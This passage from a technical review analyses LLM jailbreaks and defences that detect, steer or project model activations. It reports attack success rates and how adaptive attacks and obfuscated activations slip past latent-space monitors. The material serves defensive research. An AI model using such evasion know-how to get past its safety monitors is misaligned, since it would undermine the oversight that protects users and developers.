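Hu and colleagues argue indirectly that their prompts are data-specific. Models learn from largely the same text, so a prompt that precedes harmful responses in that text should work on more models than one that exploits a quirk of a single model. They generated attacks on Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. The diffusion-written prompts transferred considerably better than GCG suffixes or random typos. Two of the five targets were retrained versions of Llama-3-8B, so the test covers fewer than five independent models.

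Transfer between models is weak evidence that a prompt is on-manifold. Data-specific prompts should transfer, but other prompts can too. Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool another, even though they leave the image manifold. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested suffixes optimised on Vicuna, which succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. The suffixes were gibberish in every case, so their naturalness can't explain why success rates differed between models. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, so the two may share weaknesses.

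Natural prompts can also fail to transfer. In tests by Wei and colleagues, one role-play prompt that users had shared online worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4, but on none to Claude v1.3. Transfer most directly measures whether two models' safety training has the same gaps, and developers can close gaps for either gibberish or fluent text. A stronger argument would require comparing natural and unnatural prompts that succeed equally often on the original model, using target models that had not been trained against either kind.

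### Jailbreaks have no true label

For images, Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, which become rarer with more training data. The results of DAT seem to show the same for language. Training on more generated prompts made likely prompts succeed less often. When training used only generated prompts, random typos stayed nearly as effective as before, as off-manifold attacks on images did, but GCG's success rate fell by half.

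For Stutz and colleagues, the true distribution of images and labels determines whether an altered 5 is still a 5. The analogy breaks down for jailbreaks because the distribution of human text doesn't determine whether a model should answer a harmful request. Manuals and forums contain questions about explosives followed by answers, so a model that predicted human text perfectly would often comply. DAT searches for prompts that harmful answers naturally follow, then trains the model to respond differently from the text it learned from.

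The standard for an error has to come from a policy. If $a(x)$ is the developer's decision on whether the model should help with a prompt, a jailbreak is a prompt $\tilde{x}$ for which

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \text{help} \quad \text{but} \quad a(\tilde{x}) = \text{refuse}$$

where $f$ is what the model does. An on-manifold jailbreak is then a failure to generalise the policy, and more text can't correct it unless someone first decides which prompts the model should refuse.

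Past-tense requests show how hard that decision can be, because changing the tense sometimes changes the question. Someone who asks how people made a weapon a century ago may want history, and a general answer would be appropriate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of the o1 models' answers to past-tense requests were generic and of little use to an attacker, though the judges counted them as successful jailbreaks. Some of the measured jailbreaks may therefore not be errors by the model.

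Training a model against such requests can also make it refuse legitimate ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a jailbreak defence on three diffusion language models, and the harmless XSTest questions that each model newly refused included some about historical events. Stutz and colleagues improved a classifier's accuracy by training it on on-manifold examples, because each example had a correct label. The same kind of training on a chat model shifts the boundary between answering and refusing. The data don't determine where that boundary should be, so the developer has to decide how many harmless history questions the model may refuse.

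## Defences that detect or limit unusual activations

Training on a wider range of prompts changes the model's weights. A developer can also check or limit the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

### What the two pictures predict

An outlier detector fitted to harmless prompts should catch jailbreaks that leave the benign region, without needing examples of attacks. It has to either miss jailbreaks that stay inside that region or block harmless prompts too.

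Suppose a detector flags a share $D$ of jailbreaks and a share $F$ of harmless prompts. Whatever method it uses,

$$D - F \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{jailbreak}},\, P_{\text{harmless}})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of activations. If the distributions are identical, a detector that catches 95% of jailbreaks also blocks 95% of harmless prompts. A detector that catches 95% and blocks only 5% shows that the distance is at least 0.9.

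If jailbreaks push activations off the data manifold, good detection should be possible. But two kinds of ordinary text can also be easy to separate, so a detector could also work well on jailbreaks that move activations along the manifold if the harmless prompts used for comparison are too narrow.

### Limiting each coordinate

Gao and colleagues turned their "safety boundary" into a defence that squeezes activations into a narrower range. At a few layers, it replaces some of the activation's coordinates $x$ with

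$$x' = \alpha \tanh\big(\beta (x - \mu)\big) + \mu$$

where $\mu$ is a mean for that layer, computed from 400 harmful requests. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so $x'$ always lies within $\alpha$ of the mean. Close to the mean, $\tanh(u) \approx u$, so a small deviation is multiplied by $\alpha\beta$. The method therefore leaves normal values alone only if $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1. The search for good settings started at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, where a deviation of 10 shrinks to about 1 and a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05.

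An automatic search chose the layers, the share of coordinates and the two parameters. In Vicuna-7B, it chose layers including 5 and 12. The search scored each setting partly by how well the model resisted a GCG suffix, so this defence did use examples of an attack. The table shows how often Vicuna-7B refused when the researchers applied six attacks to harmful requests.

| Attack | Refused without the defence | Refused with the defence |
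|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| COLD (optimised fluent suffix) | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The average over the six attacks rises from 44% to 84%. Gao and colleagues' headline figure of over 98% matches their results for Llama-2-7B, which refused about three quarters of the jailbreaks without any defence.

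The limit did not make Vicuna-7B less useful on 1,000 ordinary instructions. Its answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 for quality without the limit and 3.33 with it. The off-manifold picture predicts this result, but ordinary instructions don't test whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The AutoDAN result is harder to reconcile with the idea of a safety boundary. Gao and colleagues report that with the defence, all activations from every type of jailbreak fell inside the ball that contains 80% of the plain harmful requests. Yet Vicuna-7B failed to refuse 79% of AutoDAN prompts, so an activation can be inside the ball without causing a refusal. Confining coordinates to a narrow range also necessarily brings activations closer together, which makes them more likely to fall inside the ball. Because the method treats each coordinate separately, it can't correct an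 activation whose coordinates are individually normal but unusual in combination.

### Linear safety regions

A detector can also learn the shape of the safe region. SaP, which Chen, As and Krause proposed in 2025, describes the region at one layer by $J$ linear inequalities:

$$\phi_j^\top h \le \xi_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, J$$

The defence flags an activation $h$ that violates any of its constraints. The activations that satisfy all of them form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a solid with flat faces. If two activations are inside this polytope, so is every point on the line between them. The polytope can therefore include empty space between two clusters of activations from safe prompts.

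The inequalities also constrain only a few directions. With, for example, 50 inequalities in 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,046 independent directions leave all 50 values unchanged. An activation can move any distance along those directions without triggering an alarm.

In the experiments in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, SaP's average AUROC over ten attacks ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 depending on the model, only slightly better than guessing. The paper promotes a competing detector, and SaP may do better with settings chosen by its own developers.

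AlphaSteer relies on the benign region more directly. As *PatchBench* (2026) describes it, AlphaSteer adds a steering term that depends on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength and $\Delta$ is a learned matrix. For malicious prompts, $\Delta h$ should approximate the refusal direction. For harmless prompts, $\Delta h$ should be zero, so the method restricts $\Delta$ to the null space of harmless activations, the directions in which they have no component.

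Because the steering term is linear, it is also zero for every weighted sum of harmless activations. AlphaSteer can therefore change a jailbreak's activation only if that activation has a component that harmless activations lack. Activations from a large and varied set of harmless prompts probably have at least a small component in nearly every direction. The developer must then approximate the null space by deciding how small a component to ignore.

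### Steering below a threshold

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steer an activation only when it crosses a threshold. They had a model give honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations. The classifier provides a unit direction $\hat{v}$ and a threshold $m$. For each token, they compute the component $\rho = \hat{v}^\top h$. If $\rho$ is at least $m$, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise, one of their two methods moves the component to a fixed target, and the other mirrors it across the threshold:

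$$h' = h + 2\alpha (m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

With $m = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, mirroring moves one component from −4 to 8, but another from 1.9 only to 2.1. The other method, with a fixed target of 6, would move both to 6.

The difference matters because ordinary text can fall below the threshold. In Llama-3.3-70B, neutral prompts from standard ability tests had components around or below the honesty threshold. Moving those components to a fixed target made the model do worse on the tests, while mirroring them preserved its abilities better. Steering every token by the same amount harmed its abilities the most.

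Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering could counteract system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. All their methods recovered much of the lost honesty and compassion. The honesty direction also worked in other settings, where it raised Llama's score on a standard honesty benchmark from 54% to 81% with the fixed target and to 76% with mirroring. They did not test jailbreaks for harmful requests. The threshold applies to only one direction, so an activation could be extremely unusual in every other direction and still pass.

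### Features that jailbreaks suppress

Assogba and colleagues obtained their steering vector from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Their sets contained about 65,000 to 131,000 features. They took 2,020 pairs of a plain harmful request and the same request inside one of five jailbreak templates. For each pair, they compared the features at the request's tokens, the ones shared by both versions. They kept the features that the template changed consistently and steered the model to reverse the change.

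This procedure requires examples of jailbreaks and involves no detection. The autoencoder's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so the procedure amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation at every token, whether or not the prompt is harmful.

Jailbreaks reduced the activation of all 25 highest-ranked features in Llama-3.1-8B, and only six of these were active at all when the request was inside a jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features of the original request rather than by introducing new ones. If so, a detector that looks for added features may find little.

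But a sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with features learned from its training text. The rest of the activation stays in the reconstruction error, which the method adds back unchanged. The analysis would therefore tend to miss the component that the off-manifold hypothesis predicts, because ordinary text never produces it.

The steering also worked on attacks that were not among the training examples, but with some loss of general performance. The table shows safety scores under PAIR, where 100 means no harmful content. The two steering columns show results when scores for general knowledge, instruction following and fluency could each fall by up to 10 or 25 points. The last column shows results when OpenAI's Moderation API, an ordinary text filter, was applied to the model's answers.

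| Model | No defence | Steering, loss up to 10 | Steering, loss up to 25 | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 30 | 68 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 25 | 34 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 32 | 67 | 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17 | 36 | 63 | 41 |

When only a small loss was acceptable, the text filter was safer than steering for all four models. When a larger loss was acceptable, steering was safer for three of them. The comparison doesn't count harmless answers that the filter would block, so it somewhat favours the filter.

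### Following a prompt's neighbours through the layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is the detector in this group with the best published results. It needs a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts, but no jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their last-token activations are to that of the new prompt. It then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless prompts $b_1, \dots, b_{10}$:

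$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{rank}_\ell(b_i)$$

If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, they have ranks 1 to 10 and their average rank is 5.5. If the 200 closest prompts are harmful and the next ten are harmless, the average rank of those ten is 205.5.

A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 averages, which the method treats as the prompt's path through the model. The method then fits an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, to the paths of harmless prompts. The forest repeatedly divides the data at random and flags points that are isolated after only a few divisions.

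The paths of jailbreaks made with AutoDAN had a recognisable pattern. In the first ten layers or so, the activations of different prompts were close together. Around layers 16 to 20, the jailbreaks were closer to harmful prompts, and after about layer 22 they drifted towards harmless ones. Some crossed back and forth more than once. The developers attribute this to competition between the harmful request and the text around it, with each dominating at different depths.

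On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of GCG jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Across ten attacks and four models, its average AUROC was 0.94, and it was the best of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 attack-model combinations. Unlike perplexity filters, it detected gibberish attacks such as GCG (average AUROC 0.96) and fluent attacks such as PAIR (0.95) about equally well.

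False alarms were even rarer, at 2%, on harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. That figure is probably too favourable, because a quarter of the harmless reference prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. But competing detectors did not benefit as much from being given such prompts. SaP's false alarms fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught also fell, from 73% to 41%. This trade-off is expected if jailbreaks push activations along the data manifold.

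A false-alarm rate of 5% would still be a problem in practice. At that rate, if 100 of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, a detector that catches 95% of them also flags 4,995 harmless prompts, so 98% of its alarms are false. In a separate test on GCG jailbreaks, MTK caught 74% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 19% at a rate of 0.1%. In this example, the 0.1% rate would mean catching 19 jailbreaks and raising about 100 false alarms.

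A developer who sees many prompts from one source could also test them as a batch with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of measurements plausibly come from the same distribution. If jailbreaks raise some score by only 0.3 standard deviations, the score is weak evidence about a single prompt, but the average over 100 such prompts would be three standard errors above normal. This test can show that a user or a data source is unusual, but it can't identify which prompt to block, and it doesn't help against someone who needs only one answer.

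### What neighbour ranks measure

Despite its name, MTK doesn't measure whether an activation has left a manifold, because ranks show only which reference prompts are closest, not how close they are. Suppose typical activations lie within 10 of their neighbours, but one activation is 100 away from ten harmless prompts and 101 away from the nearest harmful one. Its average rank is still 5.5, the same as for an ordinary prompt.

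The method therefore works because jailbreaks resemble plain harmful requests in some layers. A plain harmful request should trigger it too, as its developers intend. Its success is good evidence that the model still represents some of the original request, as Zhang and colleagues found with their toxic concept. It provides little evidence that jailbreaks move activations outside the range that ordinary text produces.

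In principle, the path of activations through the layers contains no more information than the activation at a single layer. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a last-token activation almost surely identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the activations at every other layer. But a detector based on distances can't recover all that information from one layer, and the path makes some of it easier to use.

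Suppose one harmless prompt in ten has a high rank at layer 18, and the same prompts have a high rank at layer 26. A jailbreak with a high rank at layer 18 and a low one at layer 26 looks acceptable at each layer separately, but no harmless prompt has that combination. Following the ranks across layers also helps if later layers correct unusual activations, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest. In MTK's tests, the later half of the layers worked better than the earlier half, and using all layers worked best.

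### Watching the answer

A detector can also follow the activations while the model writes its answer. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits one region to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. For each new token, it computes a Mahalanobis-type distance to the centre of each region and subtracts the distance to the malicious centre from the distance to the harmless one. It smooths this score over recent tokens and averages it over eight layers. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks the model whether the text so far is unsafe.

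Jailbreak activations often overlapped with the benign region at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the harmful region as the model answered. They crossed the threshold almost immediately in Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The system stopped an average of 95% of jailbreaks across 12 attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1.5%. These figures include the model's own check of the text, so they aren't directly comparable with MTK's.

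The drift fits the on-manifold picture fairly well, because a prompt can look harmless while the answer is recognisably about something harmful, and detailed harmful text occurs on the web. But the score is a difference between two distances, so Liu and colleagues' results show only which region the activation is closer to. The score can rise even when the activation is far from both.

### Adaptive attacks

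The detection rates above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The MTK paper also reports tests of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to evade it while still getting a harmful answer. The table compares five detectors, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Detector | What it checks | Ordinary GCG caught | Adaptive attack caught, Llama-2-7B | Adaptive attack caught, Vicuna-7B |
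|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal vector | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Linear inequalities at one layer | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | Classifier on the last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | Neighbour ranks at all layers | 95% | 76% | 85% |

Against the first four detectors, the attacks obtained harmful answers undetected in an average of 60% of attempts on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B. Against MTK, the figures were 17% and 13%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* calculates these figures by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks that the detector missed. This is correct only if the detector misses successful and failed attacks at the same rate.

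MTK's developers designed the attacks used to test it, and could only approximate what it measures. Defences often look strong in their developers' tests but weaker when other people attack them. MTK's developers say a better attack might keep activations close to those of harmless prompts in every layer.

Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, obtained harmful answers from activations that an outlier detector scored as ordinary.

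These results weaken the case for off-manifold activations as a general explanation of jailbreaks. An attack designed only to elicit a harmful answer may well produce unusual activations, because nothing in its design keeps them ordinary. But if an attack can succeed without unusual activations, they are a side effect of how people usually search for jailbreaks, not what makes a jailbreak work. A developer who relies on detecting them is then protected mainly against attackers who don't know about the detector.

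Jailbreaks could still push activations off the data manifold in a narrower sense, because each detector measures only part of an activation. An activation that evades one detector may still differ greatly from those produced by ordinary text in some other respect, like the synthetic activations of Finlayson and colleagues.

Evading detection may also make attacks less likely to succeed. In the setting where MTK did worst on Llama-2-7B, it caught only 29% of the adaptive attacks, but only 21% of the attacks obtained a harmful answer. In other settings, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, and MTK usually caught at least three quarters of the attempts. Keeping activations close to those of harmless prompts in every layer may conflict with getting a harmful answer, or the attacks may not have been good enough to do both.

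## Defences that project activations back onto the manifold

A projection defence replaces an activation with a nearby point on a learned manifold, and the model continues from there. It tries to repair the activation, whereas a detector only flags it and leaves the developer to decide whether to block the prompt. If jailbreaks work by leaving that manifold, projection should undo them. Researchers have tried the same idea on images since 2017, and its weaknesses there are well documented.

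### What a projection can remove

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the manifold, and let $\Pi$ send every point to the nearest point on $\mathcal{M}$. A point already on the manifold is its own nearest point, so

$$\Pi(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

Even a perfect projection $\Pi$ onto the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ gives no protection against on-manifold attacks, because it leaves points already on $\mathcal{M}$ unchanged. If an attacker finds an adversarial image $x'$ on $\mathcal{M}$, the classifier $f$ receives $\Pi(x') = x'$ and makes the same mistake as it would without the projection.

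Projection removes the part of a perturbation that points off the manifold and keeps the part that runs along it. Removing the first part was enough in the two-dimensional example, where almost all of the perturbation pointed off the axis.

The protection that remains can be stated exactly. Suppose that a clean image $x$ lies on $\mathcal{M}$ and an attacker moves it by at most $\epsilon$, to $x'$. The nearest point on $\mathcal{M}$ is then at most $\epsilon$ from $x'$, because $x$ itself is that close. It follows that

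$$\lVert \Pi(x') - x \rVert \le \lVert \Pi(x') - x' \rVert + \lVert x' - x \rVert \le 2\epsilon$$

The defended classifier is safe if it makes no errors on the manifold within $2\epsilon$ of $x$. The attack can succeed if there is an error on the manifold within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Projection thus reduces the problem to errors on the manifold, which Stutz and colleagues found become rarer with more training data. But Gilmer and colleagues showed with their spheres that such errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input.

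For a language model, the effect of projection depends on which of the four sets the developer projects onto. Every text prompt produces activations in the reachable set, so projecting onto that set would change nothing. Projecting onto the natural-text region might alter the activations from a gibberish suffix, but it should not change those from a harmful request written in the past tense, so the model would answer that request as before.

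Projecting onto the benign region could alter the past-tense request as well, but it would also alter legitimate requests unlike the developer's sample of harmless prompts, such as a toxicologist's question about lethal doses.

Projecting activations onto the benign region could also make the model less safe. Moving the activation of a plainly worded harmful request towards those of harmless ones would tend to weaken the refusal signal that Arditi and colleagues found, so the projection has to remove the request's harmful content too.

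### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) first tested in *PixelDefend* whether adversarial images are improbable. They trained a PixelCNN on unaltered images. This network predicts each pixel from the ones before it, which gives a probability for the whole image. Adversarial images were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than ordinary ones, although the changes were barely visible. Random noise also made images less probable but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less, so leaving the distribution was not enough to cause an error.

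Their defence looks for the most probable image $x^*$ close to the one it receives:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

An exact search would take too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value within the limit. In Song and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 32% to 70%. The method can also change an ordinary image into a more probable one, so it is not strictly a projection.

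Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short code $z$ into an image. For each incoming image $x$, the defence searches for the code that minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues argued that a good generator would reproduce ordinary images almost exactly, while adversarial images would lie farther from anything it could produce.

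In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined both defences and seven others that a major machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of the nine, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, looked robust mainly because they kept attacks from computing useful gradients. Better attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. With PixelDefend, a classifier that was 95% accurate on ordinary images fell to 9% under attack, although the defence's developers had reported 46%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

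Athalye and colleagues demonstrated the fixed-point argument on Defense-GAN. They searched the generator's own images of handwritten digits for ones that were close to a real digit but fooled the classifier. The search always succeeded, and the changes were on average only 1.46 times as large as those needed without a defence. A perfect projection would have left these images unchanged.

The real Defense-GAN usually resisted them, because gradient descent finds the nearest point only approximately and moved the images away from where the attacker had placed them. A second attack, adapted to the actual procedure, reduced accuracy only to 55%. Some of the protection therefore came from errors in the projection, and a more accurate Defense-GAN might have been easier to fool.

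### Diffusion purification

Later defences used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The best known, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to turn the result back into a clean image. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases what the picture shows.

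The denoising takes many steps, and computing an attack's gradient through all of them can require an impractical amount of memory, so early tests used rough approximations. When Lee and Kim used better gradients, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results and the PixelDefend figures from Athalye and colleagues. In every test, the attack could change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

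| Defence | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| DISCO | 47% | 0% |
| GDMP | 76% | 24% |
| ADP | 67% | 33% |
| DiffPure | 74% | 47% |

*ADBM* (2024), which also judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, found a similar figure, 46%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows exactly which random noise the defence will use, and DiffPure's accuracy dropped to 16.8%. The paper concludes that these defences mainly evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. The 16.8% figure better measures what the projection itself contributes, but real attackers can rarely predict the noise, so the higher figures are a better guide to practical protection.

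Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved adversarial CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, from an average distance of 1.08 to 3.64. Most of this movement was random. When they kept the noise fixed, purification shrank a small cloud of altered images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The diffusion model brings neighbouring images together, but around a point that depends on the noise and usually isn't the original image.

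According to a theoretical analysis, this compression acts on off-manifold perturbations and largely preserves on-manifold ones. The fixed-point argument therefore holds approximately for diffusion models too, even though they don't compute a nearest point.

Liu and Wei also found that purification made the adversarial images, as a group, statistically more like clean ones. But greater similarity did not consistently mean greater robustness across methods and settings. An activation defence could likewise produce very natural activations and still fail to stop jailbreaks.

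*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack whose changes stay closer to the statistics of natural images, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion defences to 0.0%. The paper's own purifier was more robust. These results aren't comparable with those in the table, because DiffBreak limits how different an image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, but they would be expected from the fixed-point argument.

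### Recent tests on images

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight purifiers, from simple blurring to diffusion models, in front of the same classifier. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded on an average of 16% of images. An attack computed against a ninth purifier and the same classifier succeeded on an average of 79%, and on at least 58% for each of the eight purifiers tested.

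Wang and colleagues also recorded how each purifier's output responds to small random changes in the input. They infer that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths perturbations into a consistent change. This evidence is indirect but agrees with the distances Liu and Wei measured.

The best recent evidence in favour of projection comes from *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tested a defence that compresses and rebuilds each image. Some compression programs can produce more or less realistic reconstructions, which allowed a fairly clean comparison. With one program, CRDR, a classifier kept 34.5% accuracy under adaptive attacks when the reconstructions were realistic and 16.3% when they were not. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, accuracy fell to 8.0% and 4.1%.

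Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic reconstructions keep images within the classifier's training distribution, and that invented details, such as the texture of leaves, obscure the perturbation. They found no sign that the advantage came from gradients that attacks could not use. But an attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is strong, and they consider better attacks on realistic reconstructions an open problem. They left out diffusion models because testing them at scale would have taken too much computation. They also note that Lee and Kim tested their improved purifier only with the attack that had defeated the older ones.

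The closest precedent for projecting activations in work on images is *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which uses the image-and-caption model CLIP. It adjusts the vector that CLIP computes from an image rather than the pixels. One version moves this vector towards the one for the incomplete caption "a photo of a". On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 91.1%, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method.

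CLIPure's developers chose CLIP's vectors because a strong diffusion model could hardly distinguish adversarial from ordinary images by their pixels, whereas the vectors differed clearly. The pixel result conflicts with the large differences in probability that Song and colleagues found, which suggests that how far an attack seems to leave the manifold depends on the representation and the density model. The accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that Lee and Kim had found less effective than another method against diffusion purifiers. CLIPure works differently from those purifiers, but the history of these defences is a reason to wait for independent tests.

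### A diffusion model of activations

Projecting a language model's activations back onto the manifold requires a model of what natural activations look like. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one on a billion residual-stream activations. They ran web text through Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and recorded the activations in a middle layer at every token except the special one that begins each text.

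During training, they mix an activation $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The network takes $z_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following this direction backwards in small steps turns pure noise into a new activation, or a partly noisy activation into a clean one.

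People can't judge an activation by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used three tests of quality. The main one is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two samples:

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left( \Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\,(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2} \right)$$

The comparison used 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. Two samples of real activations also differ slightly, so even a perfect generator would show a small difference. The table includes activations that a sparse autoencoder reconstructed from real ones, which is easier than generating them from noise.

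| Language model | Floor | Best diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The diffusion models did better than the autoencoders, but their distances were still more than twice the floor. The measure would also not distinguish natural activations from the synthetic ones of Finlayson and colleagues, which have the same mean and covariance.

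For the second test, Luo and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most. Generated and real activations looked almost the same after about 20 denoising steps. But the autoencoder's reconstructions also looked like real activations in such a plot, even though their Fréchet distance was larger. This test therefore can't detect finer differences.

The third test adds noise to real activations, denoises them with the diffusion model and puts them back into the language model. It is the most relevant test for a defence because it shows what the procedure does to ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the autoencoder. In the chat version of the same model, which the diffusion model had not been trained on, it rose by 0.086. The procedure therefore does not leave natural activations exactly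 unchanged, and applying it to every prompt would slightly reduce quality.

### Steered behaviour that survives projection

Luo and colleagues wanted to steer models strongly without ruining their text. In one of their examples, ordinary steering towards scientific testing made the model keep repeating a phrase about "the determination of the method".

Their remedy is to add the steering vector, mix the result half and half with noise ($t = 0.5$), and denoise it with the diffusion model in 20 steps. More noise allows more correction but preserves less of the steering. The procedure improved the balance between fluency and the intended effect when they steered sentiment, individual autoencoder features and three personality traits. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation.

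A simplified case shows which changes survive. Suppose that natural activations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\lambda$ along some direction, independently of all other directions. With a perfectly trained diffusion model and $t = 0.5$, a component $a$ along that direction becomes

$$a\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 1}}$$

plus some random noise. If $\lambda = 100$, 99.5% of the component survives. If $\lambda = 0.01$, only about 10% does. The procedure thus removes changes in directions where natural activations hardly vary and keeps those in directions where they vary a lot. Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, but the diffusion model is trained to make the same kind of correction.

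The experiment with an "evil" persona is the most informative for safety. Luo and colleagues found that steered text expressed the persona more strongly with projection than without it, at settings where both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency. When asked about privacy in the digital age, the model with projected activations described itself enjoying its users' despair. The diffusion model had learned from web text, which includes many villains, so its training gave no basis for treating such content as unnatural.

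This shows that unwanted content can survive projection onto the natural-text region. Projection may still have affected the persona, because Luo and colleagues had to steer at a strength of 3 instead of 2 to reach the same fluency. They also steered the activations directly and did not test jailbreaks. But a fluent jailbreak should be even harder to remove, since its activations already come from ordinary language. Projection could even help an attacker who can steer the model, by repairing the damage steering does to the text.

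The diffusion model also treats each token separately. A long jailbreak might produce an ordinary activation at every token but an unusual combination of them, and this method could not detect or correct that.

### Projection towards harmless activations

*MANATEE*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR conference, applies projection to jailbreaks directly. It projects towards the benign region and needs no harmful prompts for training. From the activations of harmless prompts, the method learns the score function

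$$s(h) = \nabla_h \log p_{\text{benign}}(h)$$

which gives the direction in which activations become more typical of harmless prompts most quickly. If harmless activations followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score would be $-\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. It would point back towards the mean and correct most strongly in directions where harmless activations hardly vary. *MANATEE* uses a diffusion process based on the learned score to move unusual activations towards harmless ones.

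According to the abstract, the method reduced attack success by up to 100% on certain datasets while keeping the models useful on harmless inputs. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In the best case no attack succeeded, but the success rate before the defence could have been 80% or 5%.

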